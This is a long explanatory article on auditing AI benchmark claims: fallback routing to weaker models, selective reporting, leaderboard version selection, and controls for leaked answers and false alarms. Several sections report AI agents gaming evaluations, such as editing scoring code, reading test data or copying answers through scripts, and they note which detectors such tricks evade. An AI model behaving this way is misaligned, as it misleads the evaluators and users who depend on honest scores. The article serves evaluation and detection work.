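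The team planted faults in the logs, and the checks detected 99.83% of them without flagging any clean run. After the team recalculated the affected comparisons from the correct records, 34% of the conclusions about quality and cost changed.

Some faults do not appear in the log. For example, a router might use the correct answer to choose a model, while the log shows only ordinary calls at ordinary prices. In the invented benchmark, such a router could pass every task that either route can solve, which is 96 + 18 + 16 = 130 tasks, or 65% instead of 56%.

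Hu and colleagues detect such hidden reads by rerunning the router with the hidden information changed and its permitted inputs unchanged. A sound router makes the same choice. This test caught 99.82% of the planted hidden reads. Because the researchers chose which faults to plant, neither detection rate applies to faults they didn't think of. The method also assumes that the recording software logs events correctly, so the evaluator still needs to force a fallback to check whether the recorder misses any switches.

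The grader can have a fallback too. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes an evaluation tool that uses language models to score AI agents. When a provider blocks a grading request or the grader's reply is unreadable, the tool retries or sends the request elsewhere. It did so 414 times, 53% of them after a content block, and recorded these events separately from the agents' scores.

Separate records matter because graders differ in strictness. The smallest grading model gave a median score of 7.76 out of 10 and the largest 6.27, so switching graders could change an agent's score even if its behaviour stayed the same. Provider problems stopped three of the 50 planned sets of runs. Bousetouane, whose work was supported by the company behind the tool, reports that no completed set was lost to such problems, but this is true by definition because the three stopped sets were never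 counted as completed.

### Models that hand over blocked requests

Fallbacks became a practical problem for public leaderboards in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Its safety filters screen each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity and biology and stop flagged prompts from reaching the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that Anthropic's own apps send flagged prompts to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Developers who connect directly get a refusal unless they turn on the same fallback. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, only a separate log entry shows that the model changed.

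Vals AI, an independent evaluator, published scores with and without the fallback's successes. The Fable 5 figures come from the DeepLearning.AI article, and the last row comes from Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

| Model and benchmark | Fallback answers count (%) | Fallback cases count as failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 93.18 | 55.56 |
| Fable 5, Vals Index (overall) | 75.14 | 74.92 |
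| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 85.02 | 79.03 |

On GPQA Diamond, the choice moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th, but the overall index hardly changed. An evaluator who looked only at the index would have concluded that the fallback didn't matter.

The Terminal-Bench result is a real case like the invented example. The fallback helped with 23 of the 267 tasks, and the two scores imply that 16 of those passed. Excluding all 23 tasks would give 211 of 244, or 86.5%, the highest of the three possible scores.

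Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs another leaderboard, counted the fallback's answers in Fable 5's scores and disclosed how often it was used. Opus 4.8 took over in about 8% of tasks across the company's index, 9% on Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard questions) and 2% on GDPval-AA (a test of office work and other professional tasks). Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by more than 7 points on Humanity's Last Exam. The fallback can't explain that lead, because Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions for both scores.

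For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis reported that the fallback produced about 4% of the output tokens, the pieces of text a model generates. If the fallback's answers were half as long as average, 4% of the tokens could still mean about 8% of the tasks, so this figure doesn't show that the fallback ran half as often as before.

The leaderboard labels have also become less specific. One entry in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* names the fallback model: "Claude Fable 5 (Max, Opus 4.8 Fallback)". In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5*, the newer model is labeled "Default Fallback", which can mean Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. The entries for Opus 5 have no fallback label, although *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that offensive hacking requests trigger a fallback there too. A missing label could mean that the evaluator did not enable the fallback, that it was never triggered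 or that nobody recorded it.

Even detailed disclosures of fallbacks can contain figures that are hard to reconcile. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone and 17.6% of those in which Opus 4.8 took over. Its overall rate was 22.0%, which implies that Opus 4.8 took over in about 15% of tasks, but the evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35%. They may have counted refusals and takeovers differently. The number of tasks in each group would show whether they did.

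### When to score the combined system

The combined score is the right one for a buyer who will use the whole system with the same fallback as in the test. The 93.18% on GPQA Diamond is the better guide for someone who asks science questions in Anthropic's app, while the 55.56% is better for a developer who connects directly and leaves the fallback off. Likewise, if a person fixes failed tasks during a benchmark, their work should count only if customers will have that person's help, and the reported cost should include their time.

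Some claims depend on the fallback. SEVerA's agents broke none of the formal rules in tests because a simple fallback program takes over when the model keeps breaking them. Disabling that program would remove the compliance that the developers promise.

A claim about the main model needs a separate score. If a developer says that a new model understands biology better than the old one, answers from the old one don't support that claim. The combined score can also make the main model look weaker than it is, because the filters may withhold questions that it could have answered. Counting those questions as failures doesn't solve this problem, and the evaluator would need access to the model without its filters, which outside evaluators of Fable 5 did not have.

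Combined scores also need a date, because a provider can change the filters without changing the model's name. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and later re-released it with more safeguards. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that the model's score for diagnosing faults in running software then fell from 69.67% to 50.33%, while its score on a broader set of professional tasks barely changed, at 43.3% against 43.6%. More refusals, more answers from a weaker model or a change in the main model could each cause such a drop, and an evaluator would need the route log to tell which had happened.

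## Controls for selective reporting

A route log records which system produced each pass in a run, but not how many other runs the developer made or why it published this one. Suppose a system's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points (an invented figure). If the developer runs it ten times and publishes only the best score, the published score will be about 3.1 points above the system's average.

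Developers can also choose among tasks, metrics, baselines and model versions. These choices inflate results by different amounts, so an evaluator should consider each one separately.

### How much each choice can add

For *runs*, if the scores are normally distributed, the expected excess is the standard deviation multiplied by a factor that depends only on the number of runs. The table uses the same standard deviation of 2 points.

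| Number of equal runs | Expected excess of the best over the average (points) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 5.0 |

Reporting only the best run inflates the score, and most of the inflation comes from the first few runs. An eleventh run has only a 1 in 11 chance of beating the best of the first ten, because each of the eleven is equally likely to score highest.

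Choosing among *tasks* can raise a score much more, because small groups of tasks give noisy scores. If a system has a 50% chance on each of 200 tasks, and the developer divides them into ten topics of 20, the best topic will score about 67%. Developers can also choose between versions of a benchmark. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and ran 19 agents on the old and new versions. Individual scores moved by up to 12 points and rankings by up to three places. A longer time limit also nearly closed a gap of about 20 points between two harnesses running GPT-5.4.

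Different metrics computed from the same run usually rise and fall together, so picking the best metric gains less from chance than picking the best of several independent runs. If five metrics each have a standard deviation of 2 points and a pairwise correlation of 0.8, picking the best adds about 1.0 point on average, compared with 2.3 for five independent runs. But metrics can also differ systematically. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) rescored saved outputs under different rules, and scores changed by up to 20.9 points. On MLE-Bench, one definition of success gave 34.2% and another gave 13.3%.

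A lead also depends on the baseline. If a developer compares the best of ten runs of the new system with the worst of ten runs of an equally good baseline, the expected lead is 6.2 points. Tuning the new system over many runs but running the baseline once with its default settings has a similar effect and is less obvious.

Choosing among *model versions* is different because some versions really are better. Let τ be the standard deviation of the versions' true abilities and σ that of the measurement noise. If both are normally distributed, the real share of the winner's expected advantage is

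τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If the true scores of ten versions have a standard deviation of 2 points, and measurement noise also has a standard deviation of 2 points, the top-scoring version will on average score about 4.4 points above the mean. About half of that lead comes from noise and will, on average, disappear when someone tests that version again.

### Four controls

| Control | Result if the report is sound |
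|---|---|
| Enter identical copies of one system as rivals | The copies differ by no more than chance predicts for that many entries |
| Simulate the whole selection procedure on systems with no real difference | The published lead is larger than at least 95% of the simulated ones |
| Compare the list of started runs with the list of reported runs | Every missing run has a recorded reason that doesn't depend on its score |
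| Rerun the chosen system and the baseline once on untouched tasks | The lead holds within the margin of error |

The first control needs an estimate of the difference expected by chance that accounts for the number of copies. With ten copies and a standard deviation of 2 points, the best and worst scores will differ by about 6.2 points on average. An evaluator who used the margin of error for a single pair would probably take that difference as a sign that something was wrong.

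### Simulating the selection

Developers often make several choices in a row. In a hypothetical example, a team trains five versions of its system, runs each three times, picks the version with the highest average and publishes that version's best run. The baseline gets one run. If all five versions and the baseline are equally good, and run scores have the usual standard deviation of 2 points, the published lead averages 3.0 points. Picking the version adds 1.3 points and picking the run adds 1.7.

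Under this procedure, equal systems would show a lead of at least 5 points about one time in five. A calculation that ignored the selection would give a chance of only 4%. To keep false alarms at 5%, the team would need a lead of about 7 points.

With real data, the evaluator can build the simulation from the recorded results. For each task, they shuffle the results among all 16 runs, including the baseline's, then apply the team's selection procedure and record the lead. Repeating this 1,000 times shows which leads can arise without any real difference. If an outcome includes several metrics, they have to stay together in the shuffle. The method also needs the results that the team discarded and a written selection procedure, such as a frozen plan, because a team that made its choices informally may not remember them all.

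### Identical copies on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that some companies tested many unreleased models there and published the score of only one. From January to March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google, plus another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for vision models. They found none from academic labs. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

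They also ran an identical-copy test in March 2025, entering Aya-Vision-8B twice without telling the organisers that the entries were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

Each score had a margin of about 21 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, two identical copies will differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, also attributes the gap to noise in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, noting that the intervals overlap. This is a good defence of the scoring method, but picking the best of several scores exploits that noise. With margins this wide, the best of 27 identical copies would be expected to score about 22 points above their average.

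A second test used two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. Noise alone would produce such a gap only about 3% of the time. Because the versions differed, the test shows what a developer could gain from private testing but not how much of that gain is false.

The paper's simulations are a less reliable guide to the size of the effect. In one passage, the gain from testing ten versions is about 100 points, but in another, the gain from testing twenty is about 50. These figures can't both be true under the same assumptions, because testing more versions should give a larger gain. The figure of 100 is probably left over from an earlier simulation, whose spread of scores LMArena criticised as arbitrary.

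### How quickly the advantage fades

LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports a figure of that size. On the leaderboard's scale, a score based on *n* votes between evenly matched models has a standard error of about 347/√*n* points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. With that error, the best of 50 equal copies would score about 14 points above their average. The error margins on the Aya copies were wider, consistent with only about 1,000 votes each.

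LMArena also argues that the advantage shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. This is true, but it can happen slowly if the score combines votes from before and after the selection. If a model had 2,000 votes when its developer chose it, another 2,000 would only halve the advantage. LMArena planned to label scores "provisional" until a released model had 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Calculating the score from new votes alone would remove the advantage immediately, but the margin of error would be wider.

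The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues describe it as an undisclosed privilege of a few companies. LMArena replies that its policy has been public since March 2024, that any developer can submit models while there is capacity, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025. It also argues that private testing is useful because it helps developers find their best model. This is true to the extent that the winning model scored higher because it was better, but it doesn't justify hiding the other scores, which readers need to estimate how much of the winner's advantage was due to chance.

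LMArena's first reply stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, similarly objected that this ignored the problem of companies testing dozens of models and publishing only the best result. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting how many private versions each company can test at a time, for example to three.

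Private testing also lets developers collect users' questions and train on them, and fresh votes can't remove any advantage this gives. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, adding leaderboard data to a model's training raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The added data helped little on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. If it did, the model would really be better at pleasing the leaderboard's users, and only tasks from elsewhere would show how narrow the improvement was.

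### Llama 4 and the version that users could not download

The best-known dispute over model versions began in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and announced that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena. That score put it in second place, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). The version people could download was different.

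Within days, LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made clearer that the entry was customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. TechEDT's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that this version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reproduces a user's post that ranked it 32nd. LMArena in effect ran a control for version selection by testing the version users actually got.

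Meta had some defence, since the rules did not expressly forbid customised models and the entry's name included the word "Experimental", according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions. Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate accusation that Meta had trained its models on test sets. The Decoder quotes him as calling it "simply not true". He blamed reports of uneven quality on early problems with other companies' setups.

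Later statements support the charge that Meta selected among model versions, but not the charge that Al-Dahle denied. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, who told the Financial Times that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, reports that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores.

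A report that combines scores from different versions of a model can show results that no single version achieved. Suppose three versions each score 70% on a different one of three benchmarks and 61% on the other two. Every version averages 64%, but taking the best score on each benchmark gives an average of 70%. To prevent this, a report can give each version its own row with a score for every benchmark, and identify the released version by the hash of its files. If outsiders can reach the model only through the developer's servers, the evaluator has to test the public service instead.

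### Matching started runs with reported runs

The harness can make missing runs visible by numbering every run before it starts, provided each number must have a recorded outcome at the end. For example, if a team started 240 runs, reported 200 and documented 34 exclusions, an outsider can see that six are unaccounted for and ask about them, even without their scores.

Common evaluation software makes selective reporting harder to detect. Masters and colleagues inspected 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating AI systems, and none showed the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs beside the main score. One repository handled failures in two ways, so they classified 51 entries. In 31 entries the software dropped failures without a visible count, in 11 it absorbed them into the score, and in 9 it recorded them, but not beside the score.

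The audit doesn't show how many published scores are too high. A team can add the missing counts to its paper, and software that scores every crash as zero may make a system look worse than it is. The 31 entries that drop failures are the most worrying, because dropping failures can raise a score without the report showing it. Masters and colleagues propose that teams publish a "rollout card" with the records of the runs, the scoring rules and a list of everything each score left out.

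Papers also leave out information that readers would need to spot selection. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described the benchmark, the harness, the model settings, the costs and the reasons for failures (*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*). Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older benchmarks with fixed questions averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models, which readers could have used to judge whether a score came from one attempt or many.

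In "silent subsetting", a team tests only some of a benchmark's tasks and doesn't say so or explain how it chose them. The usual motive is probably to save money, since by one estimate a full agent benchmark can cost thousands of dollars per model to run. But a subset chosen to save money can still favour one system, especially if the team picked it after a trial run.

The averages are rough. One person scored all twelve papers in a single pass, and scored two of them from only the abstract and code repository because the full text didn't load properly. Another auditor might also have scored some categories differently. For example, the original SWE-bench paper got zero for its description of an agent harness, but it tested models without one, so another auditor might have marked that category as not applicable.

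### Proving that no registered run is missing

A developer could delete an unfavourable run from the log as well as the report. To address this, *ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) checks separately whether the saved evidence is enough to recalculate a result and whether it covers every run the team committed to. If the team hid one of ten runs, an average that can be recalculated from the other nine would still pass the first check.

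In Zhu and Chang's system, a team signs a list of all planned runs before starting and gets an independent timestamp for it. Each run then produces a signed receipt linked to the previous one. Zhu and Chang tried this on 30 simulated sales between AI agents. The coverage check passed with all 30 receipts, but the verdict changed to inconclusive when they withheld one. When they instead withheld the private data needed to calculate the buyers' and sellers' gains, the coverage check still passed, but the claims about those gains became inconclusive.

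The software also gave the expected verdict on all 11 planted faults, including selective reporting, and raised no false alarms on eight harmless changes. These small tests show that the software follows its own rules, but they don't measure how often it would catch a determined cheat. In the trial, one operator controlled all the signing keys, so the roles were separated only in the software.

Receipts can't reveal runs made before the list existed or outside the system. A developer could privately test ten versions, then register a plan for the winner and follow it perfectly. Comparing the receipts with the model provider's bills might expose this, because the provider charges for unregistered runs too. This comparison wouldn't work for a developer that runs its own models on its own computers.

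### Bounds for missing trials

In an analysis of how agents fail on Terminal-Bench, Buchanan and colleagues disclosed that they had excluded roughly 27% of the trials in their source data. They kept only trials that ended in a pass, a wrong answer or a timeout by the agent. The rest had ended in infrastructure errors, such as crashed environments or interruptions at the model provider, which can happen before the agent produces a result. The exclusion applies to the failure analysis, not necessarily to the benchmark's published scores.

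Such an exclusion could leave the full pass rate uncertain. If 27% of trials are missing and, hypothetically, 60% of the rest pass, the known passes make up 0.73 × 60% = 43.8% of all trials. The full pass rate would be 43.8% if all the missing trials failed and 70.8% if they all passed. The gap between these bounds always equals the share of trials that are missing, so running more trials doesn't narrow it unless a smaller share goes missing.

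The 60% figure is accurate only if the missing trials would have passed as often as the others. That may not be true, even when trials are excluded in good faith. Buchanan and colleagues found that some Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks had too little memory. Tasks that need a lot of memory may be harder than average as well as more likely to crash. Some crashes may also be the agent's fault.

The bounds are often too wide to settle a comparison, but the evaluator can calculate what pass rate on the missing trials would change the ranking. Suppose a rival has no missing trials and passes 55% of them all. The first system would tie with the rival if about 41% of its own missing trials passed. A reader can then judge whether that rate is plausible.

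A better method is to rerun a random sample of the missing trials. If 20 of 50 reruns pass, the estimate for the full pass rate is 43.8 + 0.27 × 40 = 54.6%. The sampling uncertainty is about ±3.7 points, compared with ±13.5 points for the original bounds. The sample has to be random because letting a team choose which trials to rerun would reintroduce selection.

### Testing the winner again

When a developer may have reported a lucky run, rerunning the same system on the same tasks is enough to check. In the example with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of ten new runs would have a standard error of only 0.6 points. But if the developer also chose the tasks, metric or version to suit the results, the same tasks could favour the system again. The evaluator then needs tasks that did not influence any of those choices.

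The evaluator has to run the baseline on the new tasks too, since they may be easier or harder than the old ones. Suppose the chosen system led the baseline by 5 points on the original benchmark. If the two systems get different results on 20% of tasks, about 630 new tasks would give the evaluator an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of that size. With 100 tasks, the evaluator would often miss it.

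The new test should be run only once, with its metric and the rule for excluding trials fixed beforehand. If a developer can repeat it after a disappointing result, the best of several retests will be too high for the same reason as the original score. Someone other than the developer should therefore keep the tasks and publish the result, whatever it is.

AI systems that carry out a whole research project, from the idea to the paper, can also report selectively. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) identified four possible faults in such systems, one of which was choosing what to report after seeing the results. They designed controlled experiments to isolate each fault, and found several of the faults in two open-source systems. The faults were far easier to detect with logs and code from the whole project than with the finished paper alone.

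An evaluator can test for selection in such a system by giving it several candidate methods, each with a validation score for choosing between them and a test score for the final report. In a second trial, the evaluator swaps the candidates' test scores and leaves everything else unchanged. A sound system should choose the same candidate in both trials, apart from random variation, which the evaluator can measure by repeating them. If the system's choice follows the test scores, it is using them to select a method when they should only be used to measure the chosen method's performance.

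## Reading the control results together

An evaluator who runs controls for all five faults may get conflicting results. How much weight each result deserves depends on whether the control fired, meaning its score crossed the threshold for a problem, and whether it detected the fault when the evaluator planted one.

| | Planted fault detected | Planted fault missed or never tried |
|---|---|---|
| Control fires | The fault is probably present | Something is wrong, but possibly only in the control |
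| Control does not fire | A fault of the planted kind and size is unlikely | No evidence either way |

Suppose a control fires with probability *d* when the fault is present and *f* when it is absent. If the control doesn't fire, the evaluator should multiply the odds of a fault by

(1 − *d*) / (1 − *f*)

With *d* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, the factor is about 0.105, so even odds become a chance of roughly 10%. If nobody has planted the fault, *d* is unknown and could be as low as *f*, in which case the factor would be 1 and the result would not change the odds.

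Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to *CatchBench*, their benchmark for programs that detect agents' failures. They had planted faults in recorded tau-bench runs by changing one value in a tool call. Such an edit can leave marks that give away its position, so they ran six controls, each looking for one kind of mark, such as an odd format. All six scored at most 3.4 percentage points above chance, within the 5-point margin. The team then planted marks to check whether three of the controls could detect them. All three could, scoring 38 to 53 points above chance. The team had not tested the other three, including the one closest to the margin, so they recorded the verdict as undetermined.

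The planted fault also has to resemble the real one. In *KernelAudit*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) examined 716 GPU programs, most of them written by AI, and found none that falsified its measured running time. Their checks had caught both planted attempts to tamper with the clock but missed a planted program that hid work from the timer. The clean result is therefore some evidence against clock tampering but none against hidden work.

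The same check can belong in different columns of the table for two versions of one fault. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) checked whether agents had worked out their answers or just written them down. They then inserted the correct answer into runs that had passed. The check caught 36 of 38 cases in which the answer had no visible source, but only 2 of 45 in which a piece of code wrote it. An agent that copies an answer and prints it with a script would almost always pass.

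A few planted faults give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) tested a grader for AI code review by turning true claims about programs into false ones, for example by attributing the correct file's behaviour to the faulty file. The grader caught all 12 false claims, although the sealed prediction was 40% to 75%. If the claims are independent, this result puts the detection rate above 78% with 95% confidence. The same calculation for the two clock-tampering cases in *KernelAudit* gives a lower bound of only 22%.

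If a control signals a problem but has missed the planted fault, the evaluator should look at individual cases before blaming the benchmark. Sometimes one case is enough to reveal a flaw, such as an empty submission that passes a task, whether or not the planted faults were detected. In other cases, the control or the software around it is broken. The first evaluator in *CatchBench* left the true position of each planted fault off its list of candidates, so every program scored zero and the software reported that all six controls had failed. The team had also included a positive control, a program written to recognise the planted fault, which should always find it. Its score of zero exposed the bug, and after the repair it scored 100%.

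### One control does not cover another fault

Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, tested a correction for selective reporting on a strategy with leaked answers. Gencay judged share-trading strategies by their Sharpe ratio, roughly the average return divided by how much the returns vary. The correction, called the Deflated Sharpe Ratio, compares a strategy's ratio with the best that luck should produce in a search of the same length. The result runs from 0 to 1, and a strategy needs 0.95 to pass.

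Gencay gave one strategy the next day's return, which no trader could know. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7, compared with 1.15 for holding all the shares in equal amounts. It passed the correction with a score of 1.00 because the correction tests only whether luck could explain the result. Testing the strategy on later years didn't expose the leak either, because the new data contained it too, and the ratio there was 51.5.

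Preventing leaks doesn't control for selection. In another experiment, Gencay's software prevented the use of future prices, and a language model proposed 100 strategies. The best had a ratio of 1.69. After 102 recorded trials, luck could explain a ratio of 1.21, and the strategy's corrected score was 0.86, so it failed. In the four years held back for testing, its ratio fell to 0.18, compared with 0.60 for holding all the shares.

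As a positive control, Gencay checked that the procedure could approve a strategy, and two simple buy-and-hold portfolios passed a test on nine held-out years. Four years, however, are too few to confirm a moderately good strategy, because the test statistic is about the Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years. A true ratio of 0.6 gives 1.2 after four years and takes about eleven years to reach 2. None of the strategies chosen in five repeated searches passed the correction, but this doesn't show that they were worthless, and all of them made money in the held-out years, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70.

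In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) found a similar gap between two protections for benchmarks in which agents train machine-learning models. A scripted attacker tried both to edit the code that computes the score and to read the test data during training. The table shows the attacker's success rate, which was the same with each of two language models.

| Protection | Edits change the score | Attacker reads the test data |
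|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Compute the score with an untouched copy of the code | 0% | 100% |
| Block the test data during training | 100% | 0% |
| Both protections | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 120 runs per model, though repeats of a scripted attack add little information. Atinafu and Cohen also ran ordinary agents, which were told only to improve the score. These agents tried to edit the scoring code in half of the runs and never read the test data during training. From these runs alone, protecting the scoring code would have seemed sufficient, even though agents could still read the test data.

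Evidence that a result is real can also fail to show how the agent got it. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) distinguishes checking whether a claimed result occurred from checking whether the agent used information about the answer to get it. For example, a benchmark can confirm that a database contains the right record without showing whether the agent looked up which record to enter.

### False alarms

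Suppose leaked answers affect 8% of runs, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of clean runs. In 1,000 runs, it flags 72 of the 80 affected runs and 46 of the 920 clean ones, so only 72 of the 118 flags, or about 61%, are correct. If leaks affected 1% of runs, about 15% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

The evaluator can still estimate the share of affected runs from the share that the detector flags:

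share affected = (share flagged − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

In this example, the formula gives (11.8 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 8%. The estimate becomes very unstable when the detector flags affected runs only slightly more often than clean ones.

Catching more faults can mean many more false alarms. Li and colleagues compared two methods for finding programs that call a ready-made library for work they were supposed to do themselves. They used 114 programs that human reviewers had labelled, 34 of them violations. The audit's method caught 29 violations and raised 14 false alarms, so 67% of its flags were right. A simpler screen, based on the share of running time spent in the program's own code, caught 33 violations but raised 48 false alarms, so 41% of its flags were right. The audit's method gave no verdict on 14 programs, and the screen gave none on 6. The screen could still be useful for choosing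 which programs a person should inspect.

Measuring false alarms requires clean runs. Atinafu and Cohen ran an agent that changed nothing 120 times with each model and protection, and their detectors never flagged it for cheating. Zero false alarms in 120 runs gives an upper bound of 2.5% on the false-alarm rate. If 8% of runs were affected and the detectors caught 90% of them, a 2.5% false-alarm rate would still make about a quarter of the flags wrong. Agents that edit the scoring code for a harmless reason would be a harder test than an agent that changes nothing.

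The unprotected setting also produced mismatches, 7 with one model and 4 with the other, in which the reported score differed from the reference score without any sign of cheating. Atinafu and Cohen labelled these inconclusive. If they had treated every mismatch as cheating, the false-alarm rates would have been 5.8% and 3.3%.

Evaluators can also create clean cases by changing the reference answer. Yang and colleagues tested a scorer meant to detect memorised bug fixes by comparing the models' replies with fixes for other bugs in the same repository, where any match would be a false alarm.

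### Bugs in the audit itself

In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe five ways an audit can go wrong without any visible sign in its results, all of which they found in their own work. They were testing five safety benchmarks by editing the questions. Changing a question's format should not affect a model's score, but changing its meaning sometimes should.

| Failure | Example | Misleading impression |
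|---|---|---|
| Edits never reach the scored question | Scoring code ignored every change to the answer labels on two benchmarks | The model is unaffected by format |
| Software can't read the answers | It read 44% of one model's answers and marked the rest wrong | Edits that changed the wording seem to change the model's ability |
| The scoring breaks the benchmark's rules | It counted the more stereotyped sentence as correct | A score of 99% looks like fairness but means near-total preference for stereotypes |
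| Error margins ignore pairing | The analysis resampled original and edited questions separately | The results look less certain than they are |
| One measure covers benchmarks with opposite aims | Swapping demographic groups left the answers unchanged | A fair model looks like a broken benchmark, or the reverse |

The evidence for the pairing error is the weakest, because the team had no before-and-after comparison on the same data. The other examples show that a broken control can easily look reassuring. The team first examined the older prompt code and found that the share of label changes with no effect was 0.2% on one benchmark and 1.8% on the other. In the code that produced the scores, the figure was 100%.

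Repairs can add new bugs. While fixing that problem, the team changed the scoring of another benchmark, ToxiGen, to compare the probabilities of two possible answers. The new code checked only the model's 50 most likely next tokens, which usually included neither answer. When it found neither, it defaulted to the more common label, so changes in format and wording appeared to have no effect at all. The team noticed the bug only when it inspected the underlying probabilities.

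Li and colleagues now require six checks before they treat a result as confirmed. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark could qualify, because two of the checks were still only proposals. The study covers two models and one team's code, so it doesn't show how common these failures are elsewhere.

Audit software can also make a system look worse than it is. In *CatchBench*, a language model had to identify unnecessary permissions in 1,187 agent configurations. The software discarded five replies because a tool's name didn't exactly match the list, and counted them as finding nothing. One of the five covered a server with 622 tools. Zhao and colleagues first reported an F1 score of 0.659, about the same as a simple set of rules. They then excluded the five configurations, which raised the score to 0.695, and disclosed the exclusion.

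### An invented audit of one score

A developer reports that its agent solved 118 of 190 tasks, or 62.1%. Readers will assume the agent solved them by itself and on the first attempt. The benchmark has 200 tasks, but the developer dropped ten. An auditor counts those ten as failures, then removes every pass that a control or log entry gives reason to doubt.

| Step | Passes left | Score |
|---|---|---|
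| Published result | 118 of 190 | 62.1% |
| Count the 10 dropped tasks as failures | 118 of 200 | 59.0% |
| Remove 14 passes that needed retries | 104 of 200 | 52.0% |
| Remove 12 passes from a fallback | 92 of 200 | 46.0% |
| Remove 8 passes that an empty agent also gets | 84 of 200 | 42.0% |
| Remove 9 passes with leaked answers | 75 of 200 | 37.5% |

The 37.5% is a lower bound, not a corrected score. The agent may have been able to solve some tasks without the leaked answers, just as Opus 4.8 could probably have solved most of the SWE-bench Pro tasks whose fixes it looked up. On some tasks that an empty agent also passes, the tested agent may have refused an impossible request for the right reason. Some retries may have followed a power failure. The agent may also have solved some of the dropped tasks. If all 43 removed passes were legitimate and the agent could also solve all ten dropped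 tasks, its score would be 128 of 200, or 64.0%.

The audit showed that the developer's evidence doesn't establish the published score of 62.1%. The score could still be correct, because it is inside the range from 37.5% to 64.0%.

This range works like the earlier bounds for missing trials, and *AgentEval* (2026) calls finite bounds an established tool. In *KernelAudit*, Li and colleagues gave such a range for 62 programs that their audit selected. Reviewers judged 60 clean and one unsafe, and left one unreviewed, so between 1.6% and 3.2% of the programs were unsafe.

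The lower bound assumes that the other 75 passes are sound. If the leak detector has the rates given earlier (90% detection and 5% false alarms) and flags 13 of the 118 passes, four of which the auditor has already removed for retries, the formula implies about eight real leaks. The detector would have caught seven or eight of them, missed about one and raised five or six false alarms. The true lower bound could therefore be about one below 75, and several of the removed passes were probably sound.

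Shao and colleagues rate the evidence for each suspected shortcut from 0 to 1. Evidence that also fits a legitimate solution or a coincidence gets only 0.5 to 0.7. Rating each of the 13 flags this way would show readers how many are doubtful.

### When one pass has several faults

The 43 removed passes include nine with two faults each. Three needed retries and came from the fallback, four needed retries and had leaked answers, and two came from the fallback on tasks that an empty agent also passes. The order in which the faults are removed determines which fault each of these nine is counted under.

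| Fault | All affected passes | Removed if retries go first | Removed if leaks go first | No other fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retries | 14 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Fallback | 15 | 12 | 13 | 10 |
| Empty agent also passes | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Leaked answers | 13 | 9 | 13 | 9 |
| Total | 52 | 43 | 43 | 34 |

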